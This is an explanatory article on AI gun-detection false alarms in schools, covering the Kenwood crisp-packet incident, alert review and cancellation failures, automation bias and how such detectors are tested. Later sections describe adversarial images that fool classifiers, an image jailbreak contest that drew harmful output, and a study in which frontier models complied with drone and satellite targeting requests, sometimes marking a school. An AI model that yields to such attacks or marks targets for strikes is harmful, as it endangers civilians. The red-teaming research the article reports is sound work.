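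| Shortly before 7:04 | The software flags the object in Allen's hand, and Omnilert's monitoring team approves the image |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
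| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

At least six police cars came. Officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them, according to the lawsuit. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen said in an interview quoted in WTOP News' *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). One officer told the students that "AI is not the best".

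The district's reviewers recognised within two minutes that the object was harmless, although the software had given it a 90% score and Omnilert's own reviewer had approved the alert. The alert had been void for 17 minutes when the first officer arrived.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how that could happen and sent the findings to the superintendent in November 2025, probably on the 25th. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Smith opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came as another text message. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook it. Smith told them she noticed it only after she watched the video, tried to reach safety staff, and heard from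 the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

The students' account makes this explanation less convincing. They say Smith opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the resource officer. If so, the cancellation was already on her phone when she began to zoom in. On either account, the link still opened a picture of a suspected gunman after the reviewers had cancelled the alert, and nothing on the screen stopped her from acting on it.

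Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says that Smith "overrides the cancellation". She could have done so only if she knew about it, and she denies that she did. The phone's record of when she opened each message might show whether she knew. Clearer cancellations would help prevent similar incidents if the principal missed the message, but not if she read it and disagreed.

The district seemed unsure about its procedure. Its spokeswoman first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. She later clarified that administrators are supposed to work directly with the central security office, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

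Smith's mistake also doesn't explain why nobody in the police department stopped the response. A police sergeant had helped to cancel the alert, and ten of the fifteen recipients were in the department. The precinct still sent officers to what the police called "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". The police say they responded appropriately, given the information they had at the time. If nobody had told the officers about the cancellation, that is a fair defence of their actions, but it is a poor defence of the department.

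### Why a crisp packet looked like a gun

Blake Mitchell, a spokesman for Omnilert, told The Baltimore Banner that unusual lighting, the bag's colouring and Allen's grip on it explained the mistake. He added that most people would take the object for a gun even if they knew it wasn't one. The inspector general's report attributes the alert to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", and describes an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Allen remembers holding the bag with both hands and one finger out. When the police showed him the image, he thought it looked like a bag of chips.

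Both official explanations include the grip, and the lighting is also plausible because the sun had set about 40 minutes earlier. But both only describe the picture and don't identify what raised the score. To find out, Omnilert could edit the frame and rerun the same model, first with a plain grey bag, then in brighter light, then with an empty hand. If the score stayed high for the empty hand, the inspector general would be right that the bag hardly mattered.

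Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from releasing the image, so outsiders cannot judge how much the object looked like a gun. Omnilert's reviewer approved the alert, but the three officials cancelled it. The officials may have had more evidence, since Mitchell says his company's team reviewed an image and then sent it to the district with a short video. A packet that resembles a pistol in one frame may look like a packet again when the hand moves, so every reviewer should see the video before deciding.

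### The finding of "no bias"

The inspector general's office had also received complaints that the software flags students of colour more often than others. It concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use a person's race or gender. Omnilert cites this finding in its defence.

This reasoning is weak because a detector works from pixels, and skin colour affects those pixels. If a dark object stands out less against dark skin, particularly after sunset, the model may lose the detail that distinguishes a phone from a pistol more often for people with dark skin, even without any information about race. The Google service in the thermometer experiment didn't need such information either. This doesn't show that Omnilert's software is biased. Finding out would require comparing error rates between groups, which can't be done from a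 single false alarm.

Baltimore County has enough alerts to compare false alarm rates by skin tone. Reviewers would sort the false alarms by the apparent skin tone of the person in the picture, and do the same for a random sample of harmless camera frames in which someone holds an object. The district would then divide the number of false alarms in each group by the number of sampled harmless frames in that group and compare the results.

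Suppose the software raises 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 harmless frames, and Black students appear in 500 of the false alarms and 40,000 of the frames. The false-alarm rate would be 1.25% (500 ÷ 40,000) for Black students and 0.83% (500 ÷ 60,000) for everyone else, so the software would be wrong 1.5 times as often about Black students. With 1,000 separate incidents, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The district would have to count each incident once, because one student standing still could set off dozens of false alarms.

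Even if false alarm rates were equal, students who spend more time in front of the cameras, for example because they wait outside for a ride every evening, would still have more false alarms. What happens to a student also depends on the decisions people make after the software raises an alert.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told WMAR-2 News that he believes the system gives false alarms for Black people in situations where it would ignore a white woman walking her dog. He has also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white. The inspector general's argument about software does not address that question.

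Experimental evidence supports taking it seriously. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), the psychologist Keith Payne showed people a Black or a white face for a fifth of a second, followed by a picture of a gun or a tool. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. Smith had minutes, so the result doesn't show that race influenced her. It applies better to a reviewer who hurries or an officer with a drawn gun. A district could reduce this risk for reviewers by first showing them a crop of only the object and the hand, though skin color would still be visible.

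### The students' lawsuit

Allen and his three friends, all of them Black, sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are the company, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The students allege unlawful stops and searches, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

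The plaintiffs allege that the school system introduced the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to the complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026). They also allege that the responding officers had a picture of Allen with the chips and did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. If that is true, the officers had a last chance to catch the mistake, and better routing of the cancellation would fix only part of the problem.

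The complaint also quotes text messages sent after the search, in which the resource officer told Smith that the object was a "bag of chips not a gun" and added a laughing emoji. Smith replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The messages are evidence of how seriously the two took what had happened to the students, but not of whether Smith had seen the cancellation.

In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, told Kelleher that the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". If the officers did have the photograph, that description fits them better than it fits the three officials who rejected the software's answer within two minutes.

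In 2025 Omnilert said that "the process functioned as intended", but after the students sued, it told WMAR-2 News that what they went through "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The second statement is the better standard, and it raises the question of what the company's product does to meet it.

The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's software, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their claim is therefore more about these procedures than the model's error rate, although Engel has called for the schools to stop using the system.

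### Parkville and Oviedo

Police moved students and searched Parkville High School after a false alarm on 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the one at Kenwood. The principal told families that the police had ordered the sweep "out of an abundance of caution", according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun* (Gwilliam, 2025). Searching a building is disruptive, but it is a much safer way to check a doubtful alert than pointing guns at the person in the picture.

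In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. One of the company's analysts confirmed the alert, the school locked down, and police arrived expecting a person in camouflage with a rifle. They found a student with a clarinet, dressed in costume for a themed dress-up day. Unlike at Kenwood, the message reached everyone it was meant to, but the analyst was wrong to confirm the alert.

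ZeroEyes did not regard the alert as an error. Co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that it was better to send the police than not to. The company said the student had deliberately held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The principal told parents there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school.

That request is reasonable if the student was pretending to be a soldier, but it will not prevent many false alarms. Baltimore County had also warned families not to bring look-alike weapons to school, but nobody would have expected that warning to cover a crisp packet.

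Defending the company, a ZeroEyes spokesperson told Ars Technica that school officials ask it to forward an alert if there is any fraction of a doubt. An analyst who follows that rule forwards an alert whenever he can't rule out a gun, which takes much less evidence than concluding that there is one. If a missed gun is 100 times as bad as a needless police response, as assumed earlier, it would be right to call the police even over a 2% chance. But the officers need to know that the chance is 2%. If they hear only that a human has confirmed a rifle, they will probably assume that it is close to 100%.

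Uncertainty also seems to have been lost at Kenwood. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, Smith wrote to the resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time the officers set out, the call was for a person with a weapon. A "confirm" button has the same effect, because it records a reviewer's doubtful impression as a yes.

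### Why reviewers confirm false alarms and cancel real ones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that announced most events correctly, and others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without a computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although their instruments showed it was wrong.

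The simulator differed from gun detection in that its computer was usually right, which gave the students a reason to trust it. A reviewer who sees false alarms all day soon learns that the software is usually wrong. Automation bias is therefore probably more dangerous for people who receive alerts after this review, such as a school principal. A principal receives far fewer alerts than Omnilert's monitors do, and the company has already approved each one.

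Reviewers at the start of the chain face the opposite problem, because they almost never see a real gun. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because people who rarely find anything get used to answering "no".

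The invented district with two visible guns a year illustrates how this could affect a two-stage review like Baltimore County's. Suppose each stage removes 96% of the false alarms it receives, the share reported for Omnilert's monitors, and wrongly cancels 30% of the alerts for real guns.

| Stage | False alarms a year | Correct alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3,470 | 1.8 | 0.05% |
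| After the supplier's review | 139 | 1.3 | 0.9% |
| After the district's review | 6 | 0.9 | 14% |

The two reviews make an alert about 260 times as likely to be correct, but they also cut the share of visible guns that lead to a police call from 90% to 44%. Even the second reviewer sees a real gun in fewer than 1 in 100 alerts, so the low rate of real guns affects both reviews.

The 30% miss rate is probably too high for people reviewing gun-detection alerts. The people in the experiment had to find a small tool in a cluttered picture, while the software tells a reviewer where to look. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, 2007) later found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. A district should therefore let reviewers reverse a cancellation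 with one click. It should also measure how often they miss real guns, since nobody has published that rate for gun-detection reviewers.

Supervisors can mix images of staged guns into the pictures reviewers check, as airports do with baggage scanners. This shows how many alerts showing guns each reviewer cancels, and it makes guns less rare in the queue. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback on each answer. The software must intercept a planted picture before anyone calls the police about it.

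To reduce automation bias, the software could hide its score until the reviewer has answered. It could also let reviewers answer "cannot tell" as well as "gun" or "not a gun". "Cannot tell" would have suited the clarinet, and a phone call to the school might have settled what the object was before the lockdown.

### One channel for alerts and cancellations

The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. This should help if the app shows the alert's current status. A cancellation sent as a separate message is easy to miss among the other messages on a phone. If the system had replaced the picture with the word "cancelled" after the reviewers' decision, Smith would have seen the cancellation whenever she opened the link.

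This doesn't work for a screenshot, which is no longer connected to the alert. According to the students, the picture of Allen reached the police as a screenshot. The app could print the time and the words "not yet reviewed" across every image, and a school could forbid staff to forward images outside the app. Neither measure is foolproof, but a resource officer who received a picture with that label would have a reason to ask whether anyone had reviewed it since.

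### Fewer recipients

The inspector general also told the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts. Fewer recipients would mean fewer chances for a mistake. If at least 2,000 alerts reached staff in two years, and 12 people besides the three reviewers received each one, there were at least 24,000 occasions on which someone could have acted on a cancelled alert. One mistake in 24,000 is enough to produce a case like Kenwood, and no training course makes people reliable enough to rule that out. With three extra recipients instead of 12, the minimum would have been 6,000 occasions.

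One reason to alert many people before review is that reviewers sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who recognises the student or the object might notice the mistake. An early warning can also give people in the building time to lock a door. The district can keep most of this benefit by sending the principal the alert at once, marked as under review, and notifying everyone else only after reviewers validate the alert. At Kenwood, the review took no more than two minutes.

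### Who may call the police

Under Baltimore County's rules, the Department of School Safety notifies the police when its staff validate an alert. Since the Kenwood incident, the district has told administrators to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools if they have concerns. The police department agreed to remind resource officers of the procedure to follow after school hours.

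As an exception to the rule, a principal who sees a gun in a corridor should call 911, not the central office. But a principal who has only the software's picture knows no more than the reviewers do, and usually less. A workable rule would name one on-duty official to decide whether an alert goes to the police, with a deputy for evenings. Anyone who disagreed with a cancellation would phone that official first. If the official didn't answer within, say, a minute, the caller could call the police but would have to tell them the alert had been canceled.

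According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police officers are involved. The district can cancel an alert in the software, but it cannot call back a patrol car. Police dispatchers therefore need to be able to see the status of every alert, and should be required to check it before sending anyone. At Kenwood, four minutes passed between the principal's report and the dispatch, which would have been plenty of time to check.

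### What the dispatcher tells the officers

What officers hear on the radio affects what they see when they arrive. Paul Taylor tested this in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), in which about 300 officers went through a firearms simulator scenario where a man took a phone out of his pocket. When the dispatcher had said that the man appeared to have a gun, roughly 60% of officers shot him, about twice the share among officers who had not heard this.

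A false alarm from a camera puts officers in almost that position. The dispatcher should say where the information came from and what nobody has confirmed. For Kenwood, an accurate message would have been: "Unconfirmed camera alert for a possible gun. School security cancelled it at 7:06. The principal is asking for a check." After that message, police would have been very unlikely to send six cars and draw their guns.

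Telling officers that a report is "unconfirmed" may make them careless when the gun is real, and that danger grows if nearly every call turns out to be false. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were likely to be true. So careful wording cannot replace good review. Officers can still take an unconfirmed report seriously by keeping their distance, looking at the picture and watching the person's hands before they give orders.

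### Training with records

The inspector general's investigators were told that principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the software went live, but they could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had provided no individual training. According to UA.News, Smith had received none.

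The report recommends training twice a year for the police and the district's executive staff. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Julian Jones, a councilman and former fire chief who had asked for a review of the whole procedure, told The Baltimore Banner that "you have multiple failure points" when something goes badly wrong.

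A drill would show whether people can handle a cancelled alert at seven in the evening, while attendance logs would show only who was in the room. The district could send a marked test alert to the usual recipients, cancel it after two minutes, and record when each person opened the cancellation and whether anyone tried to call the police. The resource officer and the dispatcher should take part, because the Kenwood alert passed through both of them after the reviewers had cancelled it.

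## How testers look for identification errors

A drill with a cancelled alert tests the people who receive the alert, but not whether the software can recognise a gun. Testers can check the software in several ways, though none of them measures everything.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on stored images | Which of several detectors does best on the same pictures | How many false alarms a particular building will have |
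| Look-alike test | Which harmless objects the model takes for weapons | How often people carry those objects past a camera |
| Staged walk past installed cameras | Whether these cameras, with this software, catch a visible gun | What happens on ordinary days |
| Objects altered on purpose | Whether someone can force a particular error | How often errors happen by accident |
| Red-teaming with images | Whether people can make a general-purpose model fail | How often it fails for ordinary users |

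### Scoring on stored images

Stored images work well for comparing detectors because they are easy to reuse and every detector gets the same ones. But the score can depend more on the images than on the detector, so a supplier's score tells a buyer very little unless the supplier names the images used. Yellapragada and colleagues trained and tested five detectors separately on two collections of staged footage. Average precision for handguns ranged from 86.8 to 91.7 on the Monash Gun Dataset and from 36.5 to 48.9 on the Seville mock attack. The best detector scored 5 points higher than the worst on the Monash images and 12 points higher on the Seville footage, while each detector scored 38 to 53 points lower on the Seville footage than on the Monash images.

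A detector's score also depends on the scoring rule. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector has an AP of 94.3% if a box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5, but 69.6% when AP is averaged over stricter limits up to 0.95. The first figure is more relevant to a guard, who only needs to know where to look. But if two suppliers use different rules, a buyer may see scores of 94% and 70% for equally good products.

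Test collections also tend to leave out images of empty scenes. Yellapragada and colleagues discarded 650 frames of the Seville footage because they showed neither a person nor a gun. That is sensible in a benchmark for finding guns, but at night a school camera mostly records empty corridors, where a shadow or a fire extinguisher can cause a false alarm.

Salazar González and colleagues' 20,260 frames from a day without weapons are a better example to follow for counting false alarms. The team will not release the frames because it wants to protect the privacy of the people in them. The reason is good, but without the frames nobody else can recount the errors or test a newer detector on the same footage.

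### Look-alike tests

*Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning* (Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues, 2020) describes the Granada group's work on look-alikes. Of the 1,170 test pictures, 406 show a phone, banknote, purse or card. An earlier pistol detector from the same university had mistaken all four kinds of object for pistols, and the researchers concluded that it used the way people hold a pistol as a key feature.

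The group's second model rechecks suspected weapons. One version uses 15 small classifiers, one for each pair of the six objects in the collection (pistol or phone, pistol or card, and so on), and combines their votes. In the best result, rechecking cut false positives by 56.5% compared with a single detector, so a buyer should expect a smaller reduction. Even a 56.5% reduction would leave the invented district from earlier sections with about 1,500 false alarms a year instead of 3,470.

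A look-alike test shows how many errors a detector makes on each object, but not how often it would raise false alarms in a school, because the testers chose difficult pictures. The result also depends on what the testers count as a look-alike. Yellapragada and colleagues marked 138 of their test images as containing objects similar to handguns, but this category includes knives and shotguns, because their benchmark covers only handguns. A detector that labels a shotgun a handgun makes an error on this benchmark, though a school would still want the alert.

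The Granada collection contains no tools or musical instruments, so a school worried about cordless drills and clarinets has to film its own test. Ideally, the same people would hold a drill, a clarinet and a replica gun at the same spots in the same light. Any difference in the alerts would then probably come from the object.

IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, controls where objects sit on the body when it tests walk-through detectors. In its *Metal / Weapons Detection Test Procedures*, testers tape small objects to a cardboard vest to keep them in place. They test some objects only where people commonly carry them, so they don't put a belt buckle at shoulder height or a steel mug at the ankle. Testers of camera systems would need to fix the distance, angle and grip. They should include a clarinet held like a rifle, since ZeroEyes says the student in Oviedo held his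 that way.

### Staged walks past installed cameras

In a staged walk, someone carries an inert replica weapon past a school's existing cameras, and the testers record whether each pass triggers an alert and how long it takes. This tests many conditions that stored images leave out, such as the cameras' mounting height, glare from a glass door and network delay. The school should run the test in an empty building and tell the police and the supplier's reviewers in advance, or it could bring an armed response.

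The Escondido Union School District in California tested Omnilert's gun detection system before dawn and in daylight. The district's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes officers carrying rifles and handguns past six cameras. It does not specify whether the weapons were inert.

| Camera | Detections | The tester's comments |
|---|---|---|
| School car park 1 | 0 | An officer held up a weapon well within the advertised range |
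| School car park 2 | 2 | Both came after the low light had ended, although an officer walked around with a rifle for a long time |
| School lobby | At least 2 | None came as officers entered by the public door, and the software missed a clearly visible rifle |
| District office entrance | 3 | The camera was old, and the alerts came slowly |
| District office lobby | 7 | The tester expected many more |
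| Gate unit on trial | At least 1 | The unit has a lower resolution, and the district planned to put it at every main gate |

Some of the misses are easy to excuse. In the first car park, one officer with a rifle was so far away that the camera recorded only about 20 pixels per foot. At that scale, a 90 cm rifle is about 59 pixels long and a 20 cm handgun only 13, before the software shrinks the frame. The tester called this miss understandable and wondered whether boxes the camera itself drew on the picture had kept the software from detecting the other officer's weapon. At the public door, the tester blamed the camera's position. But the software also missed guns that were close and in plain view.

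The test doesn't give a recall figure, because EUSD counted the detections but not the passes. Seven detections in the office lobby could mean 7 out of 10 passes or 7 out of 50. The test doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. Omnilert has also had four years to improve its software since then.

Even so, the test is good evidence that performance varies from camera to camera. The same software produced seven detections on one camera and none on another, so a recall figure measured in a district's lobby may not apply to its car parks. EUSD learned this a few months before Nashville bought software from the same company.

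Campus Security Today (2026) quotes Allen Smith, who directs emergency management in the Grapevine-Colleyville district in Texas, on how his district evaluated gun detection technology. Its criteria included accuracy, low false-alarm rates, integration with existing systems and ease of use. These are sensible, but a product can only pass or fail if the district sets numerical thresholds before the test, such as alerts on at least 27 of 30 passes. The magazine also recommends good outdoor lighting at night because it helps the software detect dark grey and black guns, so testers should repeat the walks after dark.

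### Who has tested the products

Most organisations that a buyer would expect to have tested camera-based gun detection have published either no tests or tests of something else.

IPVM's public test procedure covers walk-through detectors. ZeroEyes and another supplier, Defendry, presented their camera systems at an IPVM show in May 2020, according to IPVM's *Evolv And PatriotOne Compete As NCS4 Says "Transparency Is a Priority"*, but IPVM does not seem to have published a test of such a system. It may have tested one in research available only to subscribers.

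The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) doesn't appear to have published one either. In January 2025 it asked companies for information about AI weapon detection and other equipment. DHS's *First Responder Technologies under SAVER project* (2025) describes the request as market research. DHS has assessed a related technology in the field, gunshot detection, which uses sensors to locate gunfire. IFCPP's *S&T Report Evaluates Gunshot Detection Technology for First Responders* (2023) announced the results. DHS could presumably do the same for cameras that detect guns.

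A group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, develops ways to test security sensors. The detection projects NIST lists cover X-ray, infrared, millimetre-wave and microwave imaging, radar that works through barriers, and metal detection, but not finding guns in ordinary camera footage.

ZeroEyes holds a DHS designation under the SAFETY Act, a law that limits liability for claims after acts of terrorism. In an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions, the company said that only "thoroughly tested" technologies receive the full designation. That may well be true, but buyers would still need published error counts to know how many guns the software missed, and on which cameras.

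University laboratories have published much more, but the studies from Seville, Granada and Stony Brook University (by Yellapragada and colleagues) tested research detectors, not commercial products. The only public recall figures for the current software from ZeroEyes, VOLT AI and Omnilert are therefore the suppliers' own, where they give any. Customers' alert counts, such as Baltimore County's, provide some outside evidence about false alarms but none about missed weapons.

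A test by a respected institution isn't necessarily independent. NCS4, a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's walk-through scanner. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv paid for the test, devised the criteria and edited the final report, while calling the test "fully independent". A supplier's funding doesn't make the results worthless, but a supplier that also sets the criteria and edits the findings is effectively assessing its own product.

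### A toy turtle labelled as a rifle

People can also make a model fail on purpose. In the 2017 paper *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues described a 3D-printed toy turtle whose surface they had altered to cause errors. They photographed it 100 times from many angles and ran the photographs through a widely used image classifier. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled an unaltered print of the same turtle correctly every time. The classifier also labelled an altered baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10.

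The researchers had picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the turtle did not need to look anything like a gun. The turtle showed that real-world systems can be fooled. Earlier altered pictures had often stopped fooling models when the camera moved or the light changed, which gave some hope that these systems were safe. But a model can misidentify an object like the turtle from nearly every angle, so a second camera may repeat the mistake.

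The 82% comes from a test in which researchers with full access to the classifier set out to produce this error, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The classifier also gave one label to a whole photograph of a single object, whereas a gun detector searches a busy corridor for something small.

Later work suggests that the weakness remains. Wang, Knight and colleagues at the data company Scale AI write in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that researchers have still not solved even a simple version of the problem, more than a decade after its discovery. The best-defended classifiers are still much less accurate on altered pictures than on ordinary ones, even on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They also point out that this laboratory version of the problem is unrealistic, because the public often has no access to a model's internals.

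Vision-language models have the same kind of weakness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Yunqing Zhao and colleagues altered pictures so that models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA described something else. Those models are old, and the results don't show how often a 2026 model would fail. A correct answer from a new model shown the original turtle would also prove little, because researchers designed the turtle to fool one particular classifier.

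### Recognition errors and harmful output

"Red-teaming" can mean testing whether a model sees correctly, for example whether it mistakes a phone for a gun, or testing whether someone can get it to produce harmful output, such as instructions for making a bomb. A model can do well on either kind of test and badly on the other. For example, it may refuse every dangerous request but still mistake a clarinet for a rifle.

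*Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, by Croft, reports on an image contest that the AI security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Contestants made 41,233 submissions against six models and got harmful output 14,448 times. Such a contest tests whether people can get harmful output from a model, so a supplier of gun detection can't cite a good result as evidence that its model recognises guns.

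No public red-team report appears to be devoted to AI agents that mislabel firearms in photographs, but related work covers parts of the problem. PVFH-Bench measured how leading questions mislead models about ordinary objects, and the SafeVision study measured how many weapon pictures a model catches. Vals AI tested models on targets in drone and satellite images. None of these tested the full sequence in which a model mistakes a phone for a gun in a photograph and an agent then calls the police.

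Wang and colleagues at Scale AI offer a useful way to plan such a test. They distinguish the model, the product built on it, and the wider system of people and equipment around the product. In a school, the model is the detector. The product adds the alerts and the supplier's reviewers, and the system adds the cameras, the principal, the dispatcher and the officers. At Kenwood, the system failed even though the district's reviewers corrected the model's error within two minutes, and tests on stored images could not have revealed that failure.

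The same researchers also recommend testing each safeguard separately. For an agent, this means recording the label and the action separately. Suppose testers connect an agent to a dummy phone line and show it 1,000 pictures of harmless objects. It labels 30 of them as weapons and calls the police about 12 of those. It also calls the police about 3 pictures it had labelled "unclear". The developer needs to know about both the 30 recognition errors and the 15 needless calls, because better recognition would not prevent the 3 calls about unclear pictures.

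### How much testing a claim needs

A supplier may say that its software raised no false alarms in a trial. How much this proves depends on the length of the trial. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small error rates, the solution is approximately *p* = 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule also applies to observation time, so three camera-years without a false alarm support a claim of less than one false alarm per camera-year.

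| Claim | Test needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Recall above 90% | 30 passes with a visible gun |
| Recall above 99% | 300 passes with a visible gun |
| Reviewers cancel fewer than 1% of real guns | 300 planted pictures of guns |
| Less than one false alarm per camera-year | 3 camera-years, such as 36 cameras for a month |
| Less than one false alarm a year across 9,500 cameras | 28,500 camera-years, or all 9,500 cameras for three years |

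A district can test the first claim in a morning. A supplier needs years of records from other customers to support the last claim, which the district can't test before buying.

Each false alarm during a test increases the testing time required. To support a claim of less than one false alarm per camera-year, testers need about 4.7 camera-years if they see one false alarm, 6.3 if they see two and 10.5 if they see five. A good product can also fail a short test, so testers should plan for more than the minimum time. Software that raises one false alarm every two camera-years satisfies the claim, but has only a 22% chance of raising none in three camera-years. Over 20 camera-years it would raise about 10, which gives an upper bound of about 0.85 per camera-year and supports the claim.

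By the same arithmetic, a small set of harmless pictures can prove little. Dumitru and Spînu's test images include 444 without a weapon. Even if their detector had made no mistakes on them, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 444, or 0.68% of frames. For a camera that the software checks once a second, that would allow up to 584 false detections a day.

All of these figures assume independent trials. Three hundred frames from one walk past a camera are closer to one trial than to 300. Seville's 20,260 frames come from one camera on one day, so they sample only one building. Running 1,095 cameras for one day also adds up to three camera-years, but all the cameras would record under the same weather and timetable, and the test would probably miss the school's costume day. Running twelve cameras for three months, including some dark winter afternoons, would be a better test with the same total camera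 time.

### What a useful test report contains

A buyer should be able to find the following in a test report:

- The names of whoever paid for the test, wrote the criteria and had the right to edit the text.
- The software version and the threshold. Testers should use the same threshold to count missed weapons and false alarms, since a supplier could otherwise lower it for one count and raise it for the other.
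- The position, resolution and lighting of each camera, and how many pixels the gun covered.
- The number of passes with a gun and the number of alerts, separately for each camera. For each miss, the report should state whether the gun was out of view, the software failed to recognise it or a reviewer cancelled the alert.
- The number of camera-hours of ordinary use, with the false alarms before and after human review. Realistic replicas need their own count.
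- The look-alike objects, how people held them and how many alerts each one caused.
- Error rates by the skin tone of the person in the picture. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that there is "no risk of bias based on skin color", because the platform stores no personal or biometric data and does not use facial recognition, but neither point replaces a measurement.
- The time from the gun's appearance to the alert, and from a reviewer's decision to cancel to the moment when everyone who had received the alert could see the cancellation.
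- The uncertainty of every rate, and access to the footage for an outside reviewer where privacy allows.

With invented numbers, the main result might read: "The software raised an alert on 54 of 60 passes (90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%). After human review, there were two false alarms in 10 camera-years, with an upper bound of 0.63 per camera-year." A district with 7,000 cameras could then estimate about 1,400 false alarms a year, and possibly as many as 4,400.

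## A test of frontier models on drone and satellite images

Testers scoring a gun detector only need to know which pictures show a gun. With pictures from a war, they must also judge each person and building, because a man in uniform may be a medic or may have surrendered. Vals AI gave 14 general-purpose models such pictures and published the results on 17 November 2026. According to the report's subtitle, the models "usually complied and often targeted civilians". The published figures support the claim about compliance much better than the claim about targeting civilians.

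### Three tests

The models came from eight companies. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the study, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; two versions of Google's Gemini 4; and xAI's Grok 4.7. The rest included DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and some smaller models.

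For the first test, the researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, military vehicles, villages, civilians and ambulances. They produced nearly 200 views of it from surveillance drones, bomber drones and drones that crash into their targets. An image-generating model then made the scenes look more like real footage. The models under test had to draw boxes around military targets. Jaff and Ozerov also tried real drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Opus 5.5 gave targeting information for this footage without refusing, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, so the artificial look of the other images can't be the only reason it complied.

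In the second test, the models reported whether people were visible in a drone picture. After each report of a person, the next picture showed the same spot after a simulated strike, with craters and people lying motionless. The survey went on for more than 30 rounds.

The third test used real satellite photographs of Minab, a city in southern Iran, taken in 2024 and 2025. They show a primary school beside a military compound, and a wall had separated the two for years (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). Jaff and Ozerov asked each model 32 times to mark military targets with points or boxes, sometimes limiting the request to three. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

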